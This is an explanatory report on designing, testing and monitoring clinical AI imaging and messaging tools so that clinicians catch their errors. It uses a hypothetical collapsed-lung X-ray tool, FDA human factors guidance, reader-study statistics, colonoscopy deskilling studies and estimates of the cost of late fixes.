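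In the letter, the FDA reminded providers that an unflagged scan may still show a blockage and that a specialist still has to read every scan. It also warned that a product may not cover all of the brain's arteries. A missing flag is not evidence that an artery the software never examined is clear. The FDA did not report how many providers had misused the software or whether any patients had been harmed, so the letter shows that the agency took the risk seriously but not how often misuse or harm occurred.

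The misuse could easily arise because a stroke team has to act quickly, and the flag may be the only interpretation available at that point. Vivek Bansal, a physician quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, suggested that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do the right thing under tight time constraints. A reminder to such teams is only information for safety. A screen that listed the arteries examined and marked each unflagged scan "not yet read by a specialist" would show them the same facts when they needed them.

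The reordering itself may do little harm. Suppose a radiologist has 60 X-rays waiting, takes two minutes over each, and uses the collapsed-lung tool's flags to sort the list. Three or four will have a flag, so reading those first delays everyone else by about seven minutes. The greater danger to a patient whose collapsed lung the tool missed is that the radiologist then reads the remaining X-rays less carefully or leaves them for the next shift. New flagged X-rays could also keep moving ahead of an old unflagged one, so the worklist needs a maximum waiting time.

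### Too many alerts and too little time

Whether the number of alerts is tolerable depends on who receives them. An emergency doctor who reads 20 X-rays a shift gets about one alert from the collapsed-lung tool, while a radiologist who reads 200 gets about 12, ten of them false.

The team could let only the highest-scoring flags interrupt her. About half of these are right, and she would get about two interruptions per 200 X-rays instead of 12. The other 480 flags would appear only when she opened the image. These flags mark 40 of the 100 collapsed lungs, so this works only if somebody opens every image soon enough.

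Drafts can create a similar burden. The New York health system's software wrote one for every patient message, although 80% received no reply. The researchers suggest writing drafts only where they are likely to help, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

Time pressure could make clinicians either more or less likely to accept an algorithm's advice. The FDA expects urgency to increase automation bias, but *SimClinician* cites evidence that physicians under heavy mental load are more likely to reject the advice, to preserve their autonomy. This may be because hurried people choose whichever response is quicker. If so, making accepting and rejecting take similar effort matters most on a busy shift.

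Hospitals can create time pressure through scheduling. If AI-drafted reports halve the time per CT scan and a manager responds by booking twice as many scans, radiologists lose the time they could have used to check the drafts. A manufacturer should therefore state how much time users had per case when it tested the device.

### Two screen sequences for the collapsed-lung tool

The same model could sit behind either of these sequences.

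| Step | Poor sequence | Better sequence |
|---|---|---|
| The X-ray opens | A red box and "90%" appear on the image at once | The image appears without a result, beside the patient's last X-ray |
| The doctor's own reading | The software does not ask for one | She selects "collapsed lung", "no collapsed lung" or "not sure" |
| The tool has flagged the image | "Collapsed lung", with "Accept" already selected | An outline of the suspected edge and "About 8 of 100 X-rays like this one showed a collapsed lung; the average is 1 of 100" |
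| The tool has not flagged it | A green tick and a drafted report of normal lungs | "Not flagged. This tool misses about 1 in 10 collapsed lungs." |
| She accepts a flag | One click, which also completes the report | She marks the lung edge |
| She rejects a flag | She types a reason in a separate window | She selects what the outlined line really is |
| She is unsure | The software offers no such option | One click sends the image to a radiologist |
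| The analysis fails | The X-ray looks unflagged | "No result for this X-ray. A collapsed lung is still possible." |

If the tool misses a patient's small lung collapse, a doctor working in the poor sequence sees a green tick and a finished report, and only has to sign. In the better sequence, she has to look at the lungs before she knows that the tool found nothing. If she sees the collapse, she will already have recorded it, so she would have to overrule herself to ignore it. She could still miss it, or change a correct answer as some of the mammography residents did, but the software will have stored both answers, so the hospital can count how often that happens.

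### What the extra steps cost

These steps take back time that a hospital may have bought the device to save. That is a drawback, but time saved by skipping a check isn't a real saving if the device's safety depends on that check. How much the drawback matters also depends on how much time the device saves. A one-minute check would use less than a tenth of the 13 minutes that the CT drafts reportedly saved. But AI-drafted patient messages cut response times by only about 20 seconds each, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, so a 20-second check of every message would cancel the saving.

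Extra steps take time, and they can also irritate doctors into using the tool less. In the risk analysis, the tool prevents 4.2 missed collapses per 10,000 X-rays, and better controls raise that to 6.2. If annoyed doctors stopped using the tool for a third of their X-rays, the number would fall to about 4.1, slightly lower than without the better controls.

The team should reserve the most demanding steps for cases where they prevent the most harm. Suppose that recording a reading takes 10 seconds and cuts the share of false clearances that doctors accept from 40% to 20%. The tool's raw scores show where the missed collapses are.

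| Unflagged X-rays that require a recorded reading | X-rays | Collapses among them | Doctors' time | Missed collapses prevented | Time per prevented miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,415 | 10 | 26 hours | 2 | 13 hours |
| Raw score of 20% or 50% | 1,491 | 6 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 | 3.5 hours |
| Raw score of 50% | 300 | 3 | 50 minutes | 0.6 | 1.4 hours |

Requiring the reading only for the middle group takes about a sixth of the time and keeps 60% of the benefit. These figures are based on the assumption that the reading works equally well at every score, which is optimistic if the images near the flag threshold are also the hardest for doctors.

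If the software requests a reading only when the score is raised, doctors will learn to treat the request as a sign of a possible abnormality, and its absence as a sign that the lung is probably intact. Adding some randomly chosen X-rays weakens this clue but does not remove it. A hospital that can spare 26 hours per 10,000 X-rays, about 10 seconds per patient, therefore has a good reason to request a reading every time.

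The case is easier to make for flags. If marking the lung edge or naming the outlined line takes 20 seconds, the 585 flags require a little over three hours. Under the risk analysis's assumptions, this step would reduce the number of false flags doctors act on from about 50 to 25, so avoiding each unnecessary test or treatment would take roughly eight minutes.

Another option is to add a step only when the doctor's recorded reading differs from the tool's result. This keeps routine cases fast and works well for false flags. It does not help when both miss a collapse, because matching results do not trigger the extra step.

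Drafted messages need a different rule because the danger depends on what the patient has written. A physician can send a reply about an appointment after a glance. When a patient describes new symptoms, as in the drafts about a possible blood clot and the child with ketoacidosis, the software could prompt the physician to rate the problem's urgency before it shows the draft.

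## Testing whether clinicians catch the device's errors

The team aims for the better sequence of screens to reduce the share of false clearances that doctors accept from 40% to 20%. To check whether it does, the team has to watch doctors use the tool when it is wrong.

A test in which every output is correct cannot detect uncritical acceptance, because a doctor who accepts every output scores as well as one who checks them. The follow rate is also undefined, because there are no wrong outputs to follow. The team can therefore deliberately include cases that the tool gets wrong, called seeded errors. If it adds six such X-rays, the doctor who accepts every output gets all six wrong, while the one who checks might miss one or two.

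### From mock-ups to the final test

| Stage | What users see | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Early formative trials | Mock-up screens with invented results | Whether users understand the wording and layout |
| Later formative trials | Real X-rays with the model's actual outputs | Which errors users accept, and why |
| Summative evaluation | The finished product in realistic conditions | Whether the risk controls work |
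| Checks after release | Their own patients' X-rays | Whether behaviour changes with experience |

In early trials, the team can show a few doctors a mock-up of the screen and ask what "About 8 of 100 X-rays like this one showed a collapsed lung" means to them. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) suggests asking participants at this stage to think aloud. Mock-ups can reveal misleading wording, but they reveal little about how much doctors will rely on the device, because a doctor cannot search a mock-up for the edge of a lung.

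For the later trials, the team freezes the model and runs it on X-rays not used for training or calibration, so doctors see the mistakes it actually makes. The team also uses these trials to estimate the figures it needs to plan the final test, such as how often doctors miss the same collapses without the tool.

The summative evaluation, which the FDA calls human factors validation testing, uses the final interface and people who represent its real users. The manufacturer's employees should not normally take part. Thinking aloud is no longer acceptable, because it changes how people behave. If users will receive training, the FDA wants a gap of an hour to several days between the training and the test, so that participants have time to forget some of it. For an emergency department tool, a realistic test would also include interruptions and a queue of waiting patients.

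A team could dismiss the most important result of this test, a doctor accepting the device's error, as a "test artifact". The FDA lets manufacturers use that label for errors caused by unrealistic test conditions. Its hypothetical example is a participant who did not check a component's expiry date because she did not expect expired parts in a test. A doctor who accepts a false all-clear might similarly say that she assumed the device was working. But doctors will assume that in hospital too, so the team should count her error.

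### Choosing the seeded errors

The risk analysis determines which types of error to test. For the collapsed-lung tool, the test must include false clearances and false flags. It should also include a true flag with the outline in the wrong place and an X-ray that the tool could not analyse. Because nobody can test every possible output, Davis and colleagues recommend testing representative examples from each category of AI output, as manufacturers already do with alarms. The examples from a category such as "not flagged" have to include wrong outputs as well as correct ones.

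Errors also have to be plausible. If the tool flags a collapsed lung on an X-ray of a foot, everyone will notice, and the team will learn nothing about ordinary use. If a collapse is visible only on a CT scan, doctors reading the X-ray will miss it with or without the tool. The most informative errors are those that most doctors catch when they read the image unaided. The team should still include some harder ones, because the tool may fail mainly on difficult images, and should report the results for each level of difficulty.

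The model's own mistakes are usually better test cases than invented ones, because an engineer who moves a flag to a healthy lung at random may create an error the model would never make. Invented errors are useful for testing dangerous failures that are too rare to appear in the available images, but the team should label them as invented in its analysis.

Matching the real frequency of errors is harder. The tool misses one collapse for every 942 unflagged X-rays, so a doctor would have to read about 5,650 unflagged X-rays to encounter six of these errors. At one minute each, that would take 94 hours. The team therefore has to make errors more common in the test than they are in practice. A two-hour session might look like this.

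| Tool's output | Truth | In 120 ordinary X-rays | In the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Collapsed lung | 1 | 6 |
| Flag | No collapse | 6 | 12 |
| No flag | Collapsed lung | 0.1 | 6 |
| No flag | No collapse | 113 | 96 |

In the test set, about 6% of unflagged X-rays show a collapse, compared with 0.1% in practice, which makes the tool look worse. But a third of its flags are right, compared with 15% in practice, which makes it look better. A test set that kept every rate realistic would be too expensive.

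### Errors that put users on guard

A doctor who notices three false clearances in her first 20 X-rays will start searching every image. Her later answers will show how she works with a tool she distrusts, so the team will underestimate the follow rate in ordinary use. Participants who notice no errors may also be more careful than usual because they know someone is observing them.

To limit this effect, the team can begin with a long run of correct outputs, scatter the errors irregularly through the rest and avoid telling participants how many there are. It should also withhold feedback until the end, so that participants do not learn to correct for the tool's errors as Li and Steyvers' participants did. The team should tell participants at the outset that the tool can be wrong, as users would learn from the product's labelling, and explain the seeded errors afterwards.

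To check whether wariness affected the result, the team can compare each doctor's response to her first false clearance with her responses to later ones, provided it varies the order of the images between doctors. If 45% accept the first and 25% accept the sixth, the 45% is probably closer to the rate in hospital. A stronger check is to assign doctors at random to sets with few or many errors. If the follow rate is 40% when 5% of outputs are wrong and 25% when 20% are wrong, the team should expect a rate of at least 40% for a tool that errs even less often.

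### What to count

Suppose 50 doctors each use the tool on six X-rays that it wrongly clears, giving 300 decisions. The software records their answers before and after the tool's result appears. Another 50 doctors read the same X-rays without the tool.

| Result for 300 false clearances | Number |
|---|---|
| Doctors without the tool miss the collapse | 75 (25%) |
| Doctors with the tool miss it on their first reading | 90 (30%) |
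| Doctors with the tool find it, then change their answer after seeing "Not flagged" | 30 (10%) |
| Doctors with the tool miss it in their final answer | 120 (40%) |

These counts give the follow rate and the extra errors that the tool caused:

follow rate = wrong outputs adopted ÷ wrong outputs shown = 120 ÷ 300 = 40%

extra errors = follow rate − error rate without the tool = 40% − 25% = 15 percentage points

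The team should separately calculate how often doctors abandon a correct answer:

harmful change rate = correct first answers changed to the wrong output ÷ correct first answers = 30 ÷ 210 = 14%

Those changes account for 10 of the 15 extra points. The other five come from first readings, which were worse than those of doctors who had no tool. Doctors may look less carefully when they know that a second opinion is coming. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which physicians detected less when they expected AI support. A team that used first answers as its only baseline would miss this part of the harm.

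Doctors can also harm patients by rejecting correct advice. Suppose they see 300 true flags and reject 12:

rejection rate = correct outputs rejected ÷ correct outputs shown = 12 ÷ 300 = 4%

Dismissing 4% of the 90 true flags per 10,000 X-rays means 3.6 missed collapses, almost as many as the 4 that result from accepting false clearances.

Reading time helps to explain these results. The most useful comparison is between doctors with and without the tool on the same images, since difficult images take longer anyway:

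change in reading time = median time with the tool − median time without it

If doctors spend 40 seconds on an image of a collapsed lung without the tool, but 12 seconds when the tool wrongly clears it, they have probably stopped searching the lung edges. If they spend just as long with the tool as without it and still accept the false clearance, they may have seen the collapse and doubted themselves.

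Finally, the team should report accuracy separately for correct and wrong outputs. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

overall accuracy = (share of outputs that are correct × accuracy on those) + (share that are wrong × accuracy on those)

### How a good average can hide harm

Manufacturers often test imaging tools in a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several clinicians read the same images with and without the device. Usually, half the clinicians start with the device and half without it, and several weeks pass before they see the images again. This design separates the effect of the device from differences between readers and between images.

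The usual headline result is a change in average accuracy or AUROC. Suppose an imaging device is right on 95% of cases.

| | Accuracy without the device | Accuracy with the device | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device is right (95% of cases) | 90% | 93% | +3 points |
| Device is wrong (5% of cases) | 80% | 30% | −50 points |
| All cases | 89.5% | 89.85% | +0.35 points |

Average accuracy rises slightly, even though clinicians get most cases wrong when the device is wrong, because correct outputs are 19 times as common as incorrect ones and a small gain on them outweighs the loss. A reviewer who sees only the bottom row would conclude that the device does no harm.

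The number of wrong outputs also limits how precisely a study can measure the harm. In simplified form, if every reader sees every case, the uncertainty in an average result has three sources:

variance of the average = (variance between readers ÷ number of readers) + (variance between cases ÷ number of cases) + (remaining variance ÷ number of readings)

Adding readers reduces the first and last terms but not the middle one. A study with 200 images might have only six wrong outputs. If the true follow rate varies between images with wrong outputs by a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the choice of six images alone gives the average a standard error of about 6 points, even with a thousand readers. With 24 wrong outputs, it would be about 3 points. The team can split the 24 into four sets of six and give each set to a different group of readers, which avoids making individual readers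 more suspicious.

### How many participants

In its 2016 guidance, the FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Emergency doctors and radiologists would probably count as two groups for the collapsed-lung tool, because they do different tasks with it, so the team would need at least 30 people.

The August 2026 edition replaced this guidance. According to Research Collective, the agency updated the definitions, shortened the section on documentation and removed an outline for reports. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the expectations for validation testing as fundamentally unchanged. Neither summary mentions a new minimum number of participants, so 15 per group still appears to be the general advice, though some types of device may need more.

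The sample size of 15 comes from research on finding faults in software. The 2016 guidance cites a study by Faulkner, in which 60 people tested the same program and she repeatedly drew samples from them. Samples of five found 86% of the known problems on average, but one of those samples found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. Fifteen people are therefore usually enough to reveal that a button is confusing. The FDA describes validation as mainly qualitative and says its purpose is not to measure how often an error occurs.

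Measuring reliance requires far more decisions. If none of 15 doctors accepts a false clearance, the true rate could still be substantial. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval after n participants with no failures is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Participants, none of whom fails | Upper limit of the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

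If 18% of all doctors would accept the device's error, a sample of 15 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

Comparing two designs takes more people again. Suppose the team wants to know whether its better sequence lowers the follow rate from 40% to 25%. This is less than the hoped-for fall to 20%, but it would still be worth having. The usual test accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists and requires an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is

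n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.25 and p is their average, 0.325. The result is about 152 decisions per group.

It might seem that 26 doctors with six seeded errors each would be enough, since 26 × 6 is 156. But one doctor's decisions resemble each other. If she accepts the first false clearance without looking, she will probably accept the next, so her six decisions provide less information than six decisions by different people. The within-reader correlation measures this resemblance on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means that all her decisions are the same. The team multiplies the sample by

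design effect = 1 + (errors per reader − 1) × correlation

If each reader sees six errors and the correlation between a reader's decisions is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. Each group then needs 304 decisions, or about 51 readers.

| Seeded errors per reader | Design effect | Readers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 152 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 71 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 51 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 41 |
| 24 | 5.6 | 36 |

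Increasing the errors from six to 12 reduces the number of readers needed by only 10 per group and makes every reader warier. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption that the team should check in its later formative trials.

The study would need even fewer doctors if each one used both designs, with different X-rays for each. Comparing each doctor with herself largely cancels out her general tendency to accept or question results. Under the same assumptions, about 21 doctors with six errors per design would be enough, instead of 102 across two groups. But a doctor who has just used the design that makes her record her own reading may keep looking carefully when she switches to the other, and the study would then underestimate the difference between them.

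A manufacturer therefore has good reason to run two final tests. A validation test with at least 15 people per user group, followed by interviews, shows how and why errors happen, and a larger reader study measures how often. The reader study is also the better place to record reading times, because the FDA advises against timing tasks in validation unless the manufacturer has defined them in advance as time-critical.

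### Watching for over-reliance after release

Doctors in a two-hour test have not spent months seeing that almost every X-ray the device leaves unflagged is clear. The manufacturer and the hospital therefore need to check how doctors behave after months of use.

The agreement rate, the share of outputs that users accept, is the easiest figure to collect, but it is weak evidence of whether users catch errors. Suppose a device is right 95% of the time. Users who accept every output have an agreement rate of 100%. Users who accept all the correct outputs and catch half the errors have a rate of 97.5%, but so do users who catch no errors and reject one in 38 correct outputs.

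Agreement rates are even less informative when errors are rare. The collapsed-lung tool misses 10 collapses among its 9,415 unflagged results, so doctors who find all 10 agree with 99.9% of those results, and doctors who find none agree with 100%. A hospital has to look specifically for wrong outputs, and the available methods have different weaknesses.

| Method | What it can show | Main limit |
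|---|---|---|
| Audit by an independent reader | Whether users accepted real errors | Serious errors are rare, so the audit needs many images |
| Hidden test cases | How users respond to known errors | They take time from patients and may cause false alarms |
| Reasons for overriding the device | Why users reject outputs | They reveal nothing about errors that users accept |
| Reading times | Decisions too quick for a proper check | A long reading may not be a careful one |

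**Audits** provide the most direct evidence, as long as the second reader does not see the tool's output or the original decision. Random sampling is inefficient, because a hospital would have to check about 1,000 unflagged X-rays, on average, to find one missed collapse. The hospital can start with the 300 unflagged X-rays per 10,000 that have a raw score of 50%. These contain three of the 10 false clearances and take 10 hours to read at two minutes each. The hospital should add patients who return with chest pain or have a later CT scan, and a small random sample to catch collapses with low scores. Audits also need to be prompt, because a second reader who finds an untreated collapse has a duty to make sure somebody contacts the patient.

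Even a thorough audit takes a long time to detect a change in behaviour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the follow rate from 20% to 40%, the hospital would need about 82 false clearances in each period, or about 82,000 X-rays. It would need more if the same doctor tends to make similar decisions. To get enough cases, the manufacturer would have to combine results from many hospitals, which could hide a serious problem at one of them.

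Hidden test cases avoid the long wait for real errors. A radiologist who reads 200 X-rays a day could occasionally receive an old one on which the tool is known to have failed, and a message afterwards would explain that it was a test. The software must keep the result out of real patients' records and reveal the test before anyone acts on it. Staff should know that the programme exists, and the hospital should suspend it when the queue is long. This method does not suit an emergency doctor, who knows which patients she has seen and would notice an extra X-ray. Showing her a deliberately wrong result for a real patient would be unethical. She could read test cases in a training session instead, but she would know she was being tested.

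The reasons doctors select when they override the device can help engineers improve it. If doctors often select "skin fold" when they reject a flag, engineers know what to work on. But hurried users may select whichever reason is at the top of the list, and a fall in overrides could mean either that the model has improved or that doctors have stopped checking.

Reading times work best as a prompt for an audit. If a doctor regularly signs unflagged X-rays after two seconds, she cannot have examined both lungs. A two-minute reading is harder to interpret, because she may have been interrupted. Doctors also have a legitimate interest in keeping employers from tracking every click. If managers use reading times to rank staff, doctors can leave each image open for longer. Hospitals will probably get more reliable data if they report results by team and use individual figures only for confidential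 feedback.

The FDA has not settled what testing it expects. Yoo and Bailey report in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that the agency asked in 2025 how companies monitor AI devices in use, including how people interact with them and what should trigger a reassessment. The comment period ended on 1 December 2025.

Software updates are an obvious reason to repeat the test, but the FDA's advice on them has a gap. Since 1 August 2026, the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) has guided manufacturers on when to submit human factors test results. In slides explaining the guidance, Fiala and Maiorana (2026), of the agency's human factors team, give the example of software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. If the manufacturer changes the detection algorithm but not the interface, users, setting,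 training or labelling, it does not need to submit new human factors test data.

That is reasonable for slips such as clicking the wrong button, but less so for reliance. Even if the screen stays the same, an updated model may make fewer errors, which could lead users to check less, or errors that are harder to notice. Davis and colleagues recommend periodically considering whether changed outputs need further validation. A short reader study using the new model's errors would be a sensible precaution, even if the FDA does not ask for the results.

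### Whether clinicians lose skill

A clinician may also become worse at finding abnormalities without the device. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* describes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that experienced operators gradually lose their proficiency when they only monitor an automated process.

Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish colonoscopy centres that began using AI in late 2021. The software marked possible polyps on the screen, and the centres switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the three months before AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. The 19 endoscopists had been in practice for almost 28 years on average.

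The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

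Critics have proposed other explanations. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so tiredness or haste could have lowered detection. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase in colonoscopies mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the researchers did not measure.

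Some of the study's other results are also reasons for caution. Detection fell by 15.1 points among the five female endoscopists but by only 2.9 among the 14 men, a difference that chance could explain. The overall result therefore depends heavily on a few people. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, barely changed. The detection rate in colonoscopies done with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, though this difference was not statistically significant. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI.

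A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among endoscopists who had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
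|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, it would still be a problem for a hospital that uses AI every day and needs its doctors to cope when the system fails.

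The Norwegian result does not rule out a meaningful decline either. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have masked a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline over three years, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a "reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues note that ordinary learning over that time makes this result hard to interpret too.

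A decline in unaided detection might not be harmful in itself. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may practise one part of a task less because a reliable tool does it, and attend more to other parts. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the system off. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

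Centres can feasibly audit how clinicians perform without the device when the finding is common. A centre would need about 825 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of identifying a fall in unaided detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, before allowing for differences between doctors. An emergency department with one collapsed lung per 100 X-rays would have to use archived images instead.

Loss of skill can also distort the measurement of over-reliance. Suppose doctors keep accepting 40% of the collapsed-lung tool's false clearances, while their error rate on the same images without the tool rises from 25% to 35%. The tool would then appear to cause 5 extra errors per 100 instead of 15, although patients are no safer. Budzyń and colleagues raise a similar concern about randomized trials of AI in colonoscopy. Over the same three months, detection was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it,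 an apparent improvement, but the rate had been 28.4% before the software arrived. A hospital should therefore measure its doctors' unaided performance before switching a device on, and keep that result for later comparisons.

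## Why a late correction costs more

Tests and audits help patients only if the manufacturer corrects the faults they reveal. The cost of a correction depends largely on when the team finds the fault, because until then the team keeps adding evidence, documents and installed software that rely on the faulty design.

Two faults of the collapsed-lung tool illustrate this. First, its developers did not correct the percentage for prevalence, so "90%" appears beside flags that are right about 8% of the time. Second, its one-click "Accept" button also completes the report.

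### What each correction affects

| Item | Correcting the percentage | Replacing the "Accept" button |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | A formula rescales the score, and the flag threshold changes with it | No change |
| Calibration data | The team needs emergency X-rays with known outcomes to check the new figures | None needed |
| Screen | "About 8 of 100 X-rays like this one showed a collapsed lung" replaces "90%" | The doctor marks the lung edge or selects what the outlined line really is |
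| Risk analysis | New estimates of how often doctors accept true and false flags | The same, plus the risk that the extra step puts doctors off the tool |
| Labelling | A new explanation of the figure | New instructions and pictures of the screen |
| Training | Doctors learn why a low figure still calls for a second look | Doctors practise the new step |
| Reader study | The doctors responded to "90%" | The doctors responded to a one-click screen |
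| Submission | New score, screen and evidence | New screen and evidence |
| Installed software | Score, threshold and wording must change together at every hospital | The new screen must still work with each hospital's reporting system |

Neither correction requires retraining the model. Rescaling the score keeps the X-rays in the same order, so if the team converts the threshold correctly, the tool flags the same 585 images as before. The sensitivity and specificity results therefore remain valid, but the results on how doctors respond to the tool may not.

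### The same faults at five stages

At the concept stage, the team has only sketches and a list of requirements. It redraws the button and adds a requirement that the displayed figure match how often such flags are right in an emergency department. Because of that requirement, the team will ask hospitals for consecutive emergency X-rays as well as a collection with equal numbers of healthy and collapsed lungs.

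Once there is a working prototype, programmers have to change its code. They add the formula, convert the threshold and check the result on images already reserved for calibration. Replacing the button takes longer, because they have to build a tool for marking the lung edge. The team then updates the draft risk analysis and shows the new screens to a few doctors.

If the team corrects the screens after the summative evaluation, it also has to revise the finished labelling and training materials. It has to repeat the tests too, because both sets of results came from doctors who used the faulty screens. The evaluation itself may have revealed the fault, for example if several doctors clicked "Accept" on a false flag without looking at the lung edge.

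A fault found during regulatory review can also delay the submission. An FDA reviewer might notice that the labelling gives a positive predictive value of 15% while the sample screen shows "90%". The agency can ask for more information, but the team may need months to run new user tests. If the team withdraws the submission and files another, it will probably have to pay a second fee.

After release, every hospital needs the update and every user needs to know about it. A partial update could be dangerous. If a hospital received the rescaled scores but kept the old flag threshold, the device would stop flagging any X-rays, even those that show a collapsed lung.

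### Why the team has to repeat work

McConnell (2001) gave the classic explanation for why late fixes cost more in software. Design, code, test cases and documentation all depend on the requirements, so an error in the requirements spreads to everything that follows. A medical device also depends on evidence from people.

That evidence applies only to the version they used. The team can reasonably guess that doctors will accept fewer false flags if they must mark the lung edge, but not how many fewer. It is less clear whether showing the percentage would help or harm overall. Doctors who see "about 8 of 100" may act on fewer false flags but also dismiss more true ones, which could cancel the tool's benefit.

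If the team discovers the wrong percentage on its final test images and uses those images to correct the score, it also needs new images for the final check. In its guidance on planned changes, discussed below, the FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about those data.

New data take time to collect. The team needs about 480 flags with that score to estimate the 8% figure with a range of 6% to 11%, and getting that many flags requires about 10,000 emergency X-rays. Five hospitals that each take 50 such X-rays a day would need 40 days to supply them. Archived X-rays would be quicker if the hospitals had recorded what happened to the patients.

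Users' habits also make a display harder to correct after release. After a year of seeing "90%" on most flags, a doctor may misread "8 of 100" or keep ignoring flags. If hospitals install the update at different times, a doctor who works at two of them could see both figures on the same day. Doctors new to the device have none of these habits, so the team should also test the new screen with people who have used the old one.

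### What an early and a late fix might cost

The table compares a fix made to the working prototype with one made after release to 50 hospitals. Only the FDA fee is a real price. The other figures are estimates based on staff costs of $4,000 per person-week, doctors' time at $200 an hour, and steps done one after another. Even with an early fix, the team has to do the final tests and the submission once, so the table counts only the work beyond that.

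| Item | Percentage, early | Percentage, late | Button, early | Button, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the software | $4,000; 1 week | $4,000; 1 week | $12,000; 3 weeks | $12,000; 3 weeks |
| Check calibration | $4,000; 1 week | $23,800; 6 weeks | None | None |
| Revise risk analysis, labelling and training | $4,000; 1 week | $12,000; 3 weeks | $4,000; 1 week | $12,000; 3 weeks |
| Formative trial with 5 doctors | $5,000; 1 week | $5,000; 1 week | $5,000; 1 week | $5,000; 1 week |
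| Validation test with 30 users | None | $36,000; 6 weeks | None | $36,000; 6 weeks |
| Reader study with 102 doctors | None | $72,800; 10 weeks | None | $72,800; 10 weeks |
| FDA submission | None | $44,653; 20 weeks | None | $44,653; 20 weeks |
| Update 50 hospitals | None | $40,000; 8 weeks | None | $40,000; 8 weeks |
| Total | $17,000; 4 weeks | About $238,000; 55 weeks | $21,000; 5 weeks | About $222,000; 51 weeks |

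The submission row includes $16,000 of staff time plus the fee for a 510(k), the application in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The fee for fiscal year 2027 is $28,653, or $7,163 for a small business, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. In fiscal year 2025, 51% of those submitting a 510(k) qualified as small businesses, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

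Even the full fee is only about 12% of the cost of correcting the percentage late. The fee would matter more for a high-risk device that needs premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. A 180-day supplement, one common type of change to such a device, has a fee of $95,510, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

The estimated cost of a correction at each stage is based on the same assumptions. The estimate for the concept stage covers one person-day of staff time, and the estimate for the review stage is based on the team withdrawing its submission and filing a new one.

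| When the team finds the fault | Percentage | Button |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | $800 | $800 |
| Working prototype | $17,000 | $21,000 |
| After the summative evaluation | $154,000 | $138,000 |
| During regulatory review | $198,000 | $182,000 |
| After release | $238,000 | $222,000 |

The largest increase in cost comes before release, when a correction forces the team to repeat its final tests. The last chance to make a correction cheaply is therefore just before those tests begin.

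These totals depend heavily on the assumptions. If the manufacturer could update hospitals remotely at no cost and did not need a new reader study, correcting the percentage after release would cost about $125,000, which is 7 times the cost of the early fix instead of 14 times. Testing 30 existing users as well as 30 new ones would add $12,000 in doctors' time.

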